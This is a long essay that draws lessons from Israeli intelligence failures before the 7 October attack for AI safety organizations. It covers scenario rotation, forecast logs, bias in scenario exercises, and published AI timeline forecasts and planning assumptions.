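The conception of 2023 was that Hamas could not mount a large invasion and would not risk the money Gaza received from workers in Israel and investors in the Gulf. There was real evidence for this, as Hamas had stayed out of Israel's fighting with another Gazan group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad, in August 2022 and May 2023. According to the Jerusalem Post's report on the military's inquiry, Hamas had also run a long disinformation campaign to seem deterred.

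In March 2022 Aman obtained Hamas's plan for an invasion, which Israelis called Jericho Wall and which largely matched the eventual attack. Officers treated it as an aspiration, and nobody told analysts to look for indicators that Hamas was putting it into practice. Hanauer and Connell list many that appeared anyway:

| What Israelis saw | How officers explained it |
|---|---|
| Elite Hamas battalions practised seizing Israeli villages twice a week (July 2023) | The scenario was "completely imaginary", and some of the activity was for show |
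| Gazans tried to breach the border fence (summer 2023) | Hamas would not escalate: "It's not going to happen" |
| People with maps studied the fence, eventually almost constantly | They were farmers |
| Dozens of Hamas members activated Israeli SIM cards (hours before the attack) | It was an exercise, because Hamas had done this in earlier exercises |

Some of these explanations were reasonable on their own. Suppose an officer thought there was a 2% chance that Hamas was preparing a large attack, and then saw five signs, each twice as likely to appear if Hamas was preparing one than if it was not. One sign should raise the estimate to 4%, which is easy to dismiss. If the officer judges every new sign against the original 2%, the estimate will never go above 4%. But five independent signs together multiply the odds by 32, which raises the probability to 40%. The real signs were not independent,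 since border sentries and signals analysts were partly watching the same drills. If the five signs provided only as much evidence as three independent ones, the probability would be 14%.

Even 14% would have justified some precautions, because they required little effort. The commander of one of the first battalions to respond later said that with an hour's warning he could have blocked the roads and had all his fighters equipped and in position.

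The conception also made Israel confident enough to collect less evidence about Hamas. Israel's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, cut its coverage of Gaza in 2021 and stopped collecting at night and on weekends. It also stopped listening to Hamas's walkie-talkies, which the attackers later used. Because Israel was listening less, Hamas seemed quieter than it was. Suspicion had the opposite effect on the American agencies before the Iraq war, leading them to take more satellite pictures, which made Iraq look busier.

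On the night before the attack, commanders discussed the suspicious signs and agreed that the chance of an attack in the next few hours was almost zero, according to Israel Hayom (2026). The chief of staff, General Herzi Halevi, received a briefing at about 3:30 a.m. and asked Aman to review its information with scepticism towards the idea that Hamas did not want war. Hanauer and Connell call this the first known request by a senior official for an alternative analysis of Gaza. The devil's advocate had sent his first note 16 days earlier.

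### Why his challenge failed

The unit was small. Hanauer and Connell think it had too few people to properly test assessments of all the threats Israel faced, but they doubt that any number of staff would have persuaded leaders so attached to the conception. The unit did produce a timely challenge and get it to top leaders. More staff might have produced a better challenge. The letter's reasons concern diplomacy and Palestinian politics, and a colleague with time to read raw reports might have added the drills and the captured plan, which could have turned a general warning into a forecast of a particular kind of attack.

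Hierarchy explains why other warnings had no effect. The fullest came from "V", a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200 who had recognised the drills as practice for the captured plan. She was junior, had done the research on her own initiative, and belonged to a unit that mainly collects intelligence and leaves assessment to others. The Jerusalem Post reports that on 3 October a lieutenant colonel either kept her warnings to himself or passed them on vaguely. One commander threatened a border sentry with a court-martial if she kept talking "nonsense". But the devil's advocate had addressed the head of Aman in person, so hierarchy does not explain why his warnings failed.

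Israel's political leaders had a political reason to keep the conception. Roll argues that they shared it and to a considerable extent originated it. They had built their Palestinian policy on the idea that Hamas would keep Gaza in order, and Hamas's rule gave them an argument against negotiating over a Palestinian state. This part of the case is closest to scenario capture, because doubting the assumption meant doubting the plan. It is hard to establish how much the policy influenced the analysts. In *Questions Remain About Leadership Failures in the Aftermath of Oct. 7*, Ben-Zur (2026), a former Israeli intelligence officer, suspects political influence but leaves the verdict to a formal inquiry.

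Ben-Zur also points out that Israeli law gives the prime minister great authority over intelligence without any structured mechanism to make sure he questions what he hears. Similarly, the devil's advocate could send notes to everyone, but there is no sign that anyone had to answer them. We therefore don't know whether the recipients had a good reply, had a bad one, or assumed he was disagreeing because it was his job. That last possibility would fit the experiments in which people engaged less with an assigned critic than with a sincere one.

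Some evidence counts against Hanauer and Connell's suspicion that no unit could have changed these leaders' minds. The military had raised an alert about Gaza in April 2023. The head of Aman's research division said he had drafted an emergency letter warning that Iran, Hamas and the Lebanese group Hezbollah saw a good opportunity to attack, and had planned to send it after the holiday on which Hamas struck. Halevi's request that night also shows that he could doubt the conception. Senior officers were therefore capable of doubt, and might have expressed it two weeks earlier if they had been required to answer the unit's notes in writing, though we can only guess whether they would then have moved troops.

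Rival agencies did not solve the problem either. Aman alone was responsible for assessing Egypt and Syria in 1973, but by 2023 it shared responsibility for Gaza with Shin Bet, the domestic security service, and both made the same mistake. An AI safety organization that asks a second team for its view of timelines gains little if that team started from the same assumption.

### Nobody knows how often the unit was wrong

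People remember the September challenge because an attack followed. There doesn't seem to be a public record of the unit's earlier challenges, so outsiders can't tell how many were false alarms. How a reasonable commander should have reacted to the September challenge depends heavily on that number.

Suppose a commander thinks there is a 2% chance of a major attack in the next month, and that the unit would warn of a real one 80% of the time. If the unit also warns in 40% of quiet months, its warning doubles the odds, and the commander's estimate should rise to only 4%. If it warns in just 2% of quiet months, an identical warning multiplies the odds by 40, and the estimate should rise to 45%. If the unit has to argue against every assessment, its disagreement is no evidence at all, and only its arguments can change anyone's mind.

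The unit's historians think it shouldn't be judged by how often it was right. They argue that if it were more accurate than the analysts, Aman should replace its research apparatus with this small department. In their view, the unit succeeds when it makes analysts compete over how to interpret the evidence. This is a fair standard for judging the unit's effect on analysts, but it doesn't help a commander decide how seriously to take a particular warning.

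Counting false alarms can mislead too. When no attack followed the April 2023 alert, officers considered it a false alarm and a waste of resources. V's warnings also lost credibility, because she had been giving them since 2022 and nothing had happened. During the war, Aman learned from captured documents and prisoners that Hamas had come close to invading three times, in April 2022, October 2022 and April 2023. The April 2023 alert would have counted as a failure in a forecast log. Whoever keeps a log should be able to note a near miss when later evidence reveals one, but only if the evidence comes from someone other than the forecaster. People who make bad forecasts also like to say that the event almost happened.

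An AI safety organization can keep a better record than this with almost no effort, by keeping each dated challenge and the critic's probability alongside the planners' written reply. Its critic may well be one person working part-time, which is not so different from the Israeli unit. But the critic has some advantages the Israelis lacked, since nobody is rehearsing a deception aimed at the organization and there are usually months to argue.

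### The inquiries and the reforms

The military published parts of its inquiry in February 2025. The inquiry found that officers had dismissed contrary information or reinterpreted it to fit the conception, and it harshly criticized Aman for groupthink. It recommended giving the devil's advocate unit more power, but put more weight on hiring people with broader education and keeping specialists in their posts for longer. When analysts first saw the Jericho Wall plan, they did not connect it to earlier versions, but someone with a longer memory might have. The inquiry also recommended having one official whose only job would be to look for signs of a general war.

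Aman's new chief, Shlomi Binder, approved the appointment of Moshe Schneid, a reserve brigadier general, to expand the unit, which The Jerusalem Post called "small and almost powerless". The newspaper expected it to grow to the size of a brigade and to second-guess nearly everything Aman's analysts and Unit 8200 produce. Growing would fix the unit's staff shortage, but its notes could still go unanswered. It is unclear how large the unit has become or whether anyone now has to reply to it.

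Halevi's successor, Eyal Zamir, appointed a committee under a retired general, Sami Turgeman, to judge the quality of the military's investigations. A dispute over its recommendations about individual officers drew most of the attention away from its broader lessons. Ynetnews' *IDF chief gathers senior officers to reassess intelligence ‘conceptions’* describes a study day that Zamir based on those lessons and held with about 20 senior officers. The officers concluded that having so much intelligence had made commanders arrogant, so that they felt they knew Hamas well enough to do without the experts.

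Itai Brun, who took over Aman's research division shortly after the attack, said that people need a conception to organize their thinking, and that it is useful as long as it fits the facts and the way the enemy thinks. But it is hard to notice when either has changed. Brun described some signs that can precede a surprise, but admitted that people can't always spot them.

His argument seems right, and it also applies to AI safety organizations. One way to follow his advice is to list indicators in advance. When Aman obtained the Jericho Wall plan in March 2022, someone could have listed the signs that Hamas was preparing to carry it out. The list would surely have included several battalions practising the capture of villages. When V reported exactly that in July 2023, her superiors would have had to explain why they no longer considered it a sign of preparation.

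Zamir concluded instead that the military must be able to repel an attack it fails to foresee, and in October 2026 he presented reforms based on this conclusion. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF to strengthen reserves, border communities after Oct. 7 review, chief says* reports that the military will now base its readiness on what enemies can do rather than on what it thinks they intend. It has more than doubled the forces assigned to readiness and reserve roles, and it will review its threat scenarios every six months. These changes make misjudging an enemy's intentions less dangerous, but they are expensive. An AI safety organization can't double its staff to cover every possible timeline, but it can easily copy the six-month review. Zamir has also made a surprise war the military's "reference scenario", which is itself a planning assumption and will need the same scrutiny as the old one.

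It is too early to say whether people in the military now find it easier to disagree. In August 2026, the Jerusalem Post's *October Council* reported a claim by a group representing victims' families that many soldiers still fear commanders will see them as a "nuisance" if they warn of dangers. *50 years and one day* (Milshtein, 2026), by a former head of Aman's Palestinian department, observes that Israel studied the 1973 failure for decades and then repeated much of it, including the groupthink.

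On 25 November 2026 Israel's parliament voted 65 to 50 to advance a bill for an independent state commission of inquiry into the attack, according to The Straits Times' *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry* (2026). The bill has to pass three more readings, and the commission would then have a year to produce an interim report. If the commission gets access to Aman's files, it could count the devil's advocate's earlier challenges and find out how many of them anyone answered.

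## Changing the scenario an organization plans for

The Israeli military now intends to review its threat scenarios every six months. An AI safety organization can go further and write a plan for a scenario it doesn't expect. Staff only have to say what they would do if the scenario were true, rather than win an argument as they would in a debate with an assigned critic. Comparing their answer with the current plan shows which projects make sense only under the usual assumption. The main danger, as with "what if" exercises, is that staff may come to believe the scenario they have been imagining.

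### One planning cycle

The organization keeps three or four scenarios, written so that exactly one of them must happen. Sorting them by the date when transformative AI arrives is an easy way to do this. A yearly cycle could go as follows:

1. Everyone privately divides 100% among the scenarios.
2. The organization takes the next scenario from an order it fixed in advance, so that nobody can keep skipping the awkward ones.
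3. Staff write the plan they would follow for the next two years if they knew this scenario was true, including whom they would hire and what they would stop doing.
4. They compare this plan with the current one, project by project.
5. Everyone divides 100% among the scenarios again and explains any change.

Unlike a "what if" exercise, which produces a story, the third step produces a budget. If staff plan for AI arriving after 2050 and keep every current project, either the projects are unusually robust or they didn't take the exercise seriously. An outsider who reads both plans can probably tell which explanation is right.

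Each scenario should also come with a few indicators for the forecast log. Tetlock and his co-author Scoblic recommend this pairing, according to Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020).

### Three scenarios and five projects

Suppose the imaginary ten-person organization uses three scenarios. Transformative AI arrives by the end of 2031 (a 20% credence), between 2032 and 2049 (50%), or in 2050 or later, if ever (30%). Staff write a plan for each over three years, and then rate five projects:

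| Project | By 2031 | 2032–2049 | 2050 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools for monitoring AI agents | Useful | Useful | Useful |
| Advice to governments on reporting AI incidents | Useful | Useful | Useful |
| Doctoral scholarships in AI safety | Wasteful | Useful | Useful |
| Technology to verify a treaty on AI chips | Neither | Useful | Neither |
| Spending the whole reserve fund by 2029 | Useful | Wasteful | Wasteful |

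The ratings are invented, but the sorting method comes from *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014), which calls an investment robust if it is useful in all or most scenarios and wasteful in none. The monitoring tools and the advice to governments are useful in all three scenarios. The scholarships fail only if AI comes soon, because the students would graduate too late. The treaty technology is useful only in the middle scenario but does no harm in the others. Spending the reserve makes sense only if AI arrives by 2031.

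A robust project isn't necessarily better than one that depends on a single scenario. The organization thinks its work would do six times as much good if AI arrived by 2031. Suppose the monitoring tools achieve one unit of good in every scenario, before allowing for those higher stakes. Spending the reserve achieves three units if AI comes by 2031 and costs one unit otherwise, because the organization runs out of money. The expected values are:

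- Monitoring tools: 0.2 × 6 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0
- Spending the reserve: 0.2 × 6 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = 2.8

So the riskier project is the better choice at a credence of 20%. The two are equal at one in seven, or about 14%, and below that the monitoring tools are better. Drift from 20% to 60% would not change the choice, since spending the reserve is better at both figures. But if the evidence supports a credence of only 10%, the organization would be making a mistake by spending its reserve.

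### Changing the exercise without changing the work

An organization should change the scenario in its planning exercise every year, but it should not change its actual work to fit. That would do a lot of damage, because it would start scholarships one year and cancel them the next, and its grantees could never plan ahead. The exercise takes about 2% of staff time if everyone spends a week on it each year.

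Giving the scenarios equal turns in the exercise also doesn't mean giving them equal shares of the work. Suppose the three plans would assign eight, three and one of the ten staff to testing AI models for dangerous abilities. The simple average is four. But the scenarios have decision weights of 60%, 25% and 15%, which reflect both the organization's credences and the higher stakes if AI comes soon. The weighted average is 5.7, and settling on four people because each scenario had had its turn would ignore both the credences and the stakes.

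The comparison should still be able to change plans. The organization could decide beforehand to review any project that turns out wasteful in two of the three scenarios, and to make it more flexible if possible. For example, it might release the reserve in yearly instalments and set a condition for each one.

### Shell and the Pentagon

Shell is the usual example of successful scenario planning. According to Phadnis and colleagues, it took up the method in the late 1960s and became famous for how well it coped with the sudden rise in oil prices in 1973. Its planners had written scenarios in which oil-producing countries restricted supply, so managers had already thought about how they would respond. By 1981, 38% of Fortune 1000 companies said they used scenario planning.

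One company's success is weak evidence, since few people tell stories about firms whose scenarios were useless. Phadnis and colleagues mention a study that found a correlation between scenario planning and faster growth, but strong companies may have more time for planning. Shell's aim was also somewhat different from an AI safety organization's. Arie de Geus, one of Shell's planners, described the purpose as "changing minds, not making plans". An AI safety organization wants staff to consider more futures without the exercise itself changing how likely they think each one is.

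The Pentagon's two-war standard shows what can happen when an organization keeps the same scenarios for too long. In 1993 its Bottom-Up Review sized American forces for two large regional wars at nearly the same time, using attacks by Iraq and North Korea as illustrations. The next major review, in 1997, kept the standard. That year the National Defense Panel, a group of outside experts, worried that it had become a way to justify the forces the services already had. When a scenario determines budgets, some people will defend it whether or not they think it's likely. In a small organization, the people whose jobs exist only in the 2031 plan will have the same reason to defend it, so the director should tell them early that an exercise won't decide anyone's job.

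### RAND's alternative

RAND's assumption-based planning keeps the existing plan and tests its assumptions. Planners first list the assumptions, much as in the key assumptions check. For each one that could fail within the plan's lifetime, they choose *signposts*, which are warning signs that it is failing. They also choose *shaping actions*, which make failure less likely, and *hedging actions*, which prepare for failure.

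Suppose the organization's plan assumes that AI companies will keep letting its researchers test unreleased models. A signpost would be a company delaying access twice in a row. A shaping action would be to negotiate a written agreement now, and a hedging action would be to learn to do useful tests on openly available models. The organization can use only signposts and hedging actions for the assumption that AI will arrive by 2031, because it has little power over the timing and might not want to make the assumption true.

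This takes less work than writing a new plan every year, and it may be enough for an organization with one clear plan and a few known weak points. But staff who have planned for short timelines for five years may leave that assumption off the list. Writing a budget for 2050 forces them to notice it, because half of their current projects will look strange in that budget.

### The Federal Reserve's stress tests

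The US Federal Reserve changes its scenario every year. It describes a hypothetical recession, estimates how much large banks would lose in it, and uses the results, in part, to set how much capital they must hold. In the 2026 scenario, which covers 32 banks, unemployment rises to 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices fall by 39%, according to Reg Report's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026).

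Changing the scenario each year makes it harder for banks to prepare for one particular recession and neglect the others. But the changes are fairly small. Unemployment peaked at 10% in both the 2024 and 2025 scenarios, and every year's scenario is a severe recession with falling property prices. Small changes suit a test of whether banks can survive a recession. However, an AI safety organization that changed its scenario in the same way, from AI arriving in 2029 to 2030 and then 2031, would have a new scenario each year without ever questioning its main assumption.

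The Federal Reserve has been reforming its stress tests. It announced in December 2024 that it would modify them, proposed changes in April 2025 and asked for public feedback that October, according to Independent Banker's *Fed finalizes scenarios for annual stress test* (2026). In *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), it invited comment on the models that estimate losses under a scenario. It also invited comment on the 2026 scenarios before using them, and the final versions, announced in February 2026, were much the same as the proposed ones.

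Being open about a bank stress test lets outsiders find mistakes, but it also gives banks more time to adjust to the test. If nobody's budget depends on the exercise, a safety organization doesn't have this problem and can show its scenarios to critics at the start.

In 2026 the Federal Reserve also went ahead with its new scenario without changing banks' capital buffers. It kept the existing buffers until 2027, when it can recalculate them with models that take the feedback into account. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, said waiting would give it the chance to correct any deficiencies in the models. After that it will probably average the buffers over several years so that one year's scenario has less effect, according to PwC's *Fed stress test scenarios and SCB freeze* (2026). A safety organization could follow both examples by running its first exercise without changing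 any projects and waiting for a full round of scenarios before making a large change.

### When every scenario looks likely

The main objection to all this comes from experiments that Tetlock described in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He asked political experts to imagine various ways in which Canada might break up, and did the same with the future of Japan's economy. According to the economist Bryan Caplan's summary for Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities for all the possible outcomes added up to about 100% before the exercise. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%.

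Tetlock's explanation is that details make a story easier to believe. "Canada breaks up" is vague, but an expert can picture Quebec leaving, the Maritime provinces staying with Ontario, and Alberta considering joining the United States. Each step seems plausible, and thinking about them makes it hard to keep the other possibilities in mind.

LeCompte's *Expert Political Judgment*, a review of Tetlock's book, reports that the effect was stronger for scenarios of change than for scenarios in which things stayed the same, and stronger among experts than among people with only a general knowledge of the subject. Tetlock divided his forecasters into *hedgehogs*, who explain most things with one big idea, and *foxes*, who use many ideas and criticise their own. Foxes usually forecast better, but in this exercise they made larger errors than hedgehogs, and foxes who specialised in the topic were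 affected most. This is worrying for AI safety organizations, which try to hire open-minded specialists and mostly write scenarios about dramatic change.

The exercise also seems to have made forecasts less accurate, though the evidence is limited. Canada did not break up, so anything that raised the experts' probabilities of a break-up would worsen their scores. The same exercise might have improved scores on a question where something dramatic happened. The totals are stronger evidence, because probabilities that add up to 158% are wrong whatever happens.

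Rotation could therefore lead staff to overestimate the probability of three scenarios instead of one. The standard remedy is to make people's probabilities add up to 100%. This fully corrects the error if the exercise inflates every probability by the same factor. Suppose the staff start at 20%, 50% and 30%, and after the exercise give 32%, 79% and 47%, for a total of 158%. Dividing each figure by 1.58 restores the original estimates.

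But a rotating exercise concentrates on one scenario at a time. Suppose this year's exercise uses the middle of three scenarios, and staff raise its probability from 50% to 75% while leaving the others at 20% and 30%. The total is now 125%, and dividing each probability by 1.25 to bring the total back to 100% gives 16%, 60% and 24%. The middle scenario ends up 10 points higher and the other two end up lower, although nobody has learned anything about AI.

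This is why staff give probabilities before the exercise as well as after it. Staff who can't name any evidence for the extra 10 points should go back to 50%. When Tetlock showed his experts that their totals were too high, hedgehogs tended to return to their original forecasts, while foxes tended to keep the relative probabilities from the exercise, as in the calculation above. Foxes generally had better forecasting habits, but here the hedgehogs' response was better, at least where the exercise had contained no new evidence.

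Even if staff never make this correction, rotation may do less harm than planning for the same scenario every year. Suppose a year of planning for a scenario multiplies its weight by 1.5 before staff make the total 100% again. After three years of planning for AI by 2031, their credence in that scenario would rise from 20% to 46%:

(0.2 × 1.5³) / (0.2 × 1.5³ + 0.8) ≈ 0.46

If they instead planned for each of the three scenarios once, all three weights would grow by the same factor, and the credences would end where they began. This assumes that every exercise has an equally strong and lasting effect, which is unlikely. If the effect fades within a year, the scenario they planned for last will always seem a little too likely, but they won't keep overestimating the same one.

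Training may help too. The Good Judgment Project taught some of its forecasters to develop scenarios and to make the probabilities of the options add up to 100%. The training took less than an hour a year, and Collins, in *Better forecasting*, calls it a rare case in which teaching people about their biases improved their judgment. It covered much more than the 100% rule, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to that rule.

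### A field test with transport planners

Phadnis and colleagues ran the closest thing to a field test of the practice. American transport agencies wanted help choosing investments such as highways, ports and rail lines for the next 30 years, and invited executives, planners and other experts to three one-day workshops. A few days beforehand, each expert said whether the agency should make each investment and how confident they were. The researchers assigned each expert to one of three or four scenarios. In the morning the experts discussed their own scenario in a group and used poker chips to vote on which investments would be useful or wasteful in it. In the afternoon they heard from all the groups. The experts answered the original questions again after each session.

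At a workshop for an ocean port, experts changed 288 of 404 judgments after spending a morning working with a single scenario. When an investment was useful in their scenario, 63% of the changes were in its favour, and when it was wasteful, 69% were against it. The scenario influenced their advice even though the questions were about what the agency should do in general over 30 years and each expert knew that other groups had different scenarios.

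That resembles scenario capture, but the researchers didn't ask how likely each scenario was. The experts may instead have learned something real about a port or a highway from the discussion. The researchers also used the same groups' votes to classify investments as useful or wasteful, so an expert persuaded by a colleague to support a project could have both voted for it and recommended it. No control group spent the day talking without scenarios.

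After the experts had heard all the scenarios, their average confidence was almost the same as before the workshop (81.4% against 81.1%), although most individual judgments had changed. In two earlier experiments with students, scenarios made people less confident in one and more confident in the other. The new result is slight evidence against the worry that hearing several scenarios makes all of them seem more likely, but the experts were rating their confidence in a recommendation, not the probability of a future.

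The workshop for a federal agency compared rigid and flexible ways to invest. The share of recommendations for the least flexible option, committing to specific projects, fell from 65% before the workshop to 50% afterwards, while support for one of the more flexible options rose from 12% to 23%. This shift toward flexibility may be the most useful effect for a safety organization, because a flexible plan does less damage if the staff's credences are wrong.

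Experts were less likely to change judgments they had started out completely certain about. At the port, they changed 37% of those judgments, compared with 71% overall. Part of the difference arises because someone who is already certain can't become more confident. Even so, a single exercise will probably have the least effect on the staff who are surest about short timelines. Nobody knows what happens when people repeat the exercise every year, because each expert in these workshops did it once and didn't have to face the consequences of the decision.

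### Scenario work on AI

Several groups have written AI scenarios that an organization could borrow. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* has five, from a plateau to an intelligence explosion, each with two endings and a list of assumptions. They differ mainly in whether AI speeds up its own development and whether one developer dominates. The Centre built them from nine true-or-false factors, chosen from an initial 25. Of the 512 possible combinations, it removed those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy.

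Because of the last filter, nobody should treat the set as a guide to what is likely. For example, the team left out worlds in which powerful open models are available and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It left them out because misuse matters more to policymakers, and said explicitly that such worlds were not unlikely. Staff who planned for all five scenarios would never plan for a world like this, and might gradually forget that it was possible.

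Borrowed scenarios also go out of date. The Centre finished its set in April 2025. In its plateau scenario, AI progress has levelled off by late 2026, but METR's November estimate for Anthropic is evidence against a plateau. An organization that wants a slow scenario now needs one that begins with fast progress and explains what stops it.

Convergence Analysis, a research group that promotes scenario planning for AI, founded an informal AI Scenarios Network, where researchers from different organizations regularly criticised each other's scenarios. The Centre's team took part, and also talked to the people behind *AI 2027*. Such meetings are an easy way to find missing scenarios, as long as some participants expect slow progress.

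Rethink Priorities, a research organization, published a proposal by Marie Davidsen Buhl for a group that would do this work for the whole AI safety community. The group would pick important changes that might happen within about five years, work out how organizations should respond, and run simulations with their leaders. Buhl thought no single organization had enough reason to pay for this, since all of them would benefit. A pilot with two people studying one scenario for a month would cost about $16,000 in salaries. She was only moderately enthusiastic, because the best people for the job might do more good elsewhere and the group might not discover much that was new. It is unclear whether anyone has taken up the proposal.

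Her six examples included a frightening AI incident that transforms politics, strong evidence that human-level AI is a year away, and a war between the United States and China. None of the six was a scenario in which AI progress simply stalls. They were only examples, but a group that prepared for all six could still be taking short timelines for granted.

In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project asks people who propose a policy to test it by writing a plausible story in which it makes the world better. The team found a fault in its own plan this way. Its story had the United States and China agreeing to pause AI development, but much of the technology to verify such an agreement didn't exist yet. The team added an earlier crash programme to develop that technology and changed its current policy priorities to match.

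This kind of scrutiny tests whether a plan works in the scenario it was written for, whereas rotation tests whether it works in others. The AI Futures Project warns that the biggest risk of writing a scenario may be anchoring on it too much, and that painstaking detail can make the writer overestimate how likely the scenario is. Its answer is to write many scenarios and prefer policies that work in most of them.

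The group spent most of its time for a year on the plan, and published it in July 2026 as *AI 2040: Plan A*. In the story, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction, but thinks it is plausible enough to aim for. One reader pointed out that the plan assumed political leaders would have adopted the AI safety community's view of AI by 2028, and that it left out the possibility of the government taking over the AI companies. The reader asked the group to at least list its political assumptions.

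In November the authors moved their forecasts sharply earlier, although a year of writing about 2040 might have led them to expect later dates. This is little evidence against Tetlock's effect, because the forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, and *Plan A* is about governments agreeing to slow it down. A better test would be to ask the authors how likely they think such an agreement is and compare their answer with what they would have said before they started writing. They don't seem to have published an estimate from either time.

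## Combining the practices in an AI safety organization

No AI safety organization appears to have said publicly that it uses all four practices, though some may use them all privately. AI companies have published parts of them, such as lists of assumptions, staff surveys and forecasts.

### What AI companies publish

The clearest list of planning assumptions comes from Google DeepMind. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, give four, and say what each one means for the company's safety work:

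| Assumption | What follows for the plan |
|---|---|
| Nothing fundamental stops AI at human level | People can't supervise such systems alone, so AI has to help |
| Powerful AI by 2030 is plausible | Favour safeguards that engineers can quickly add to current training methods |
| AI may speed up AI research in a runaway loop | There may be little time to react, so AI may have to do more of the safety work |
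| AI's general abilities won't jump far ahead of inputs such as computing power | Test the approach as AI improves, and leave the most extreme abilities for later |

The plan only needs the first three assumptions to be possible. If powerful AI doesn't arrive by 2030, the company will have built some safeguards earlier than it needed to. But the plan relies on the fourth assumption being true. Shah and colleagues accept that if AI went in one step from current chatbots to replacing all human work, they would very likely have missed some major problem, so the company most needs warning signs for this assumption. "Plausible" is a reasonable word for the 2030 assumption, since the plan might be much the same whether the probability is 15% or 40%. But the word is too vague for anyone to use the document to notice the team's estimate drifting from 15% to 40%.

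Anthropic's 2023 statement of its core views on AI safety describes a range of scenarios for how hard the problem is, from one in which safety is fairly easy to one in which it may be impossible. The range does not cover when powerful AI will arrive.

Anthropic has also surveyed its staff about the future, and *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026) gives the sample sizes as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults. A single survey can't show whether the staff's beliefs have drifted, because staff see more of the technology than the public does and may have expected rapid progress before they joined.

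METR's 2026 survey used the same wording to ask about the past, present and future. Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's staff reported the smallest changes of any group, and METR suspects this is because they had in mind earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them. If so, reminding staff of a past error on the same subject might make them more careful, though METR's staff may differ from the other groups in other ways.

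An organization can also rely too heavily on a staff survey. In early 2026 Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the jobs of its entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) points out that this judgment rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model. One key question was whether the model had less than a 50% chance of reaching that level within three months with modest improvements, and one of the 16 had never directly answered it.

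### Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI

Anthropic is unusual in giving a date for what it calls "powerful AI", roughly a system that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can run as millions of copies. But it has described the date in several ways. The table draws on *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) and *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), two essays by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei. It also draws on earlier statements quoted by Ord and by Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

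| When | How Anthropic or Amodei put it |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Could come as early as 2026, or take much longer |
| January 2025 | Most likely in 2026 or 2027 |
| February 2025 | Possibly by 2026 or 2027, almost certainly by 2030 |
| March 2025 | "We expect" it in late 2026 or early 2027 |
| January 2026 | Could be only one or two years away, or considerably further |
| June 2026 | Likely if AI's scaling laws hold for another year or two |

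Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, says it is unclear what probability Anthropic had in mind. Some of Anthropic's statements sounded like more than 50% and others like about 25%. Redwood assumed 50% and estimated 6% itself. It would count the forecast as clearly false if AI obviously couldn't automate AI research, or most remote white-collar work, by the start of July 2027, so the forecast is still open.

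The missing probability affects how much anyone could learn if powerful AI doesn't arrive on time. If Anthropic meant 50%, an arrival on time would favour its view over Redwood's by about eight to one (0.50/0.06), but a failure to arrive would favour Redwood's by less than two to one (0.94/0.50). If Anthropic meant 25%, a failure to arrive would favour Redwood's view by only 1.25 to one. An organization whose date passes without powerful AI could therefore be right to conclude that little has changed.

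Earlier predictions would help more, but Redwood found few. In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Redwood thought this hadn't come true and was a poor indicator anyway. AI was probably writing most of the code at Anthropic by then, yet staff reported being only 20% to 40% faster.

Redwood therefore worked out what Anthropic should expect. For powerful AI to arrive in March 2027, research engineers would need to be almost three times as fast by June 2026 and five times as fast by September, and AI would have to do virtually all of their work by December. Redwood itself expected them to be about 1.75 times as fast by the end of 2026. It also said in advance that if progress by June matched the fast timeline, it would raise its probability from 6% to perhaps 15%. If progress fell between the two timelines, Redwood would move its forecasts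 earlier, and it thought Anthropic should probably move its own later.

METR's November estimate suggests that Redwood was too cautious about 2026. Redwood had guessed that making engineers ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only 70%, and METR's central figures imply a slightly larger speedup than that. Either engineers have sped up far more than Redwood expected, or AI is helping with much besides engineering, or METR's estimate is too high. None of these explanations would show that Anthropic's date is right.

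In May 2026 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, made some of the nearer predictions that Redwood had wanted. AInauten's *AI will help make a Nobel prize-winning discovery within a year* reports that he made the prediction in its title, and also said that companies run solely by AI would have millions of dollars in revenue within 18 months and that AI would be able to design its own successors by the end of 2028. The revenue prediction is easy to check, but the Nobel prediction isn't, because the prize usually comes years after the discovery.

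A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* guessed that the date had become a "slightly stale" company line that nobody had withdrawn. Whether or not the guess is right, any organization that publishes a date without setting a time to revisit it runs this risk. OpenAI, by contrast, has clearly labeled its own date as a planning assumption. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company plans internally around having automated AI research by March 2028, and that the date may be quite wrong. Redwood still couldn't tell how much of the date was forecast and how much was ambition.

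### A yearly cycle for 30 people

Suppose the imaginary organization has grown to 30 people and still gives transformative AI by the end of 2031 a 20% chance. It appoints a recorder, someone outside the leadership who keeps the forecasts and questionnaire answers and reports to the board. The year could go like this:

1. **January.** Four people, including at least one who doubts the planning scenario, choose ten indicators and record how likely each is under that scenario and under a rival.
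2. **February to April.** Two people write the case for a neglected scenario. The planners reply in writing within a month, and an outsider judges the reply.
3. **July to September.** Six people write a two-year plan for a different neglected scenario, so that nobody spends half the year on one story. Everyone then compares it with the current plan.
4. **November.** The recorder scores the log and compares the staff's credences with an outside panel's. The director writes a response for the board.

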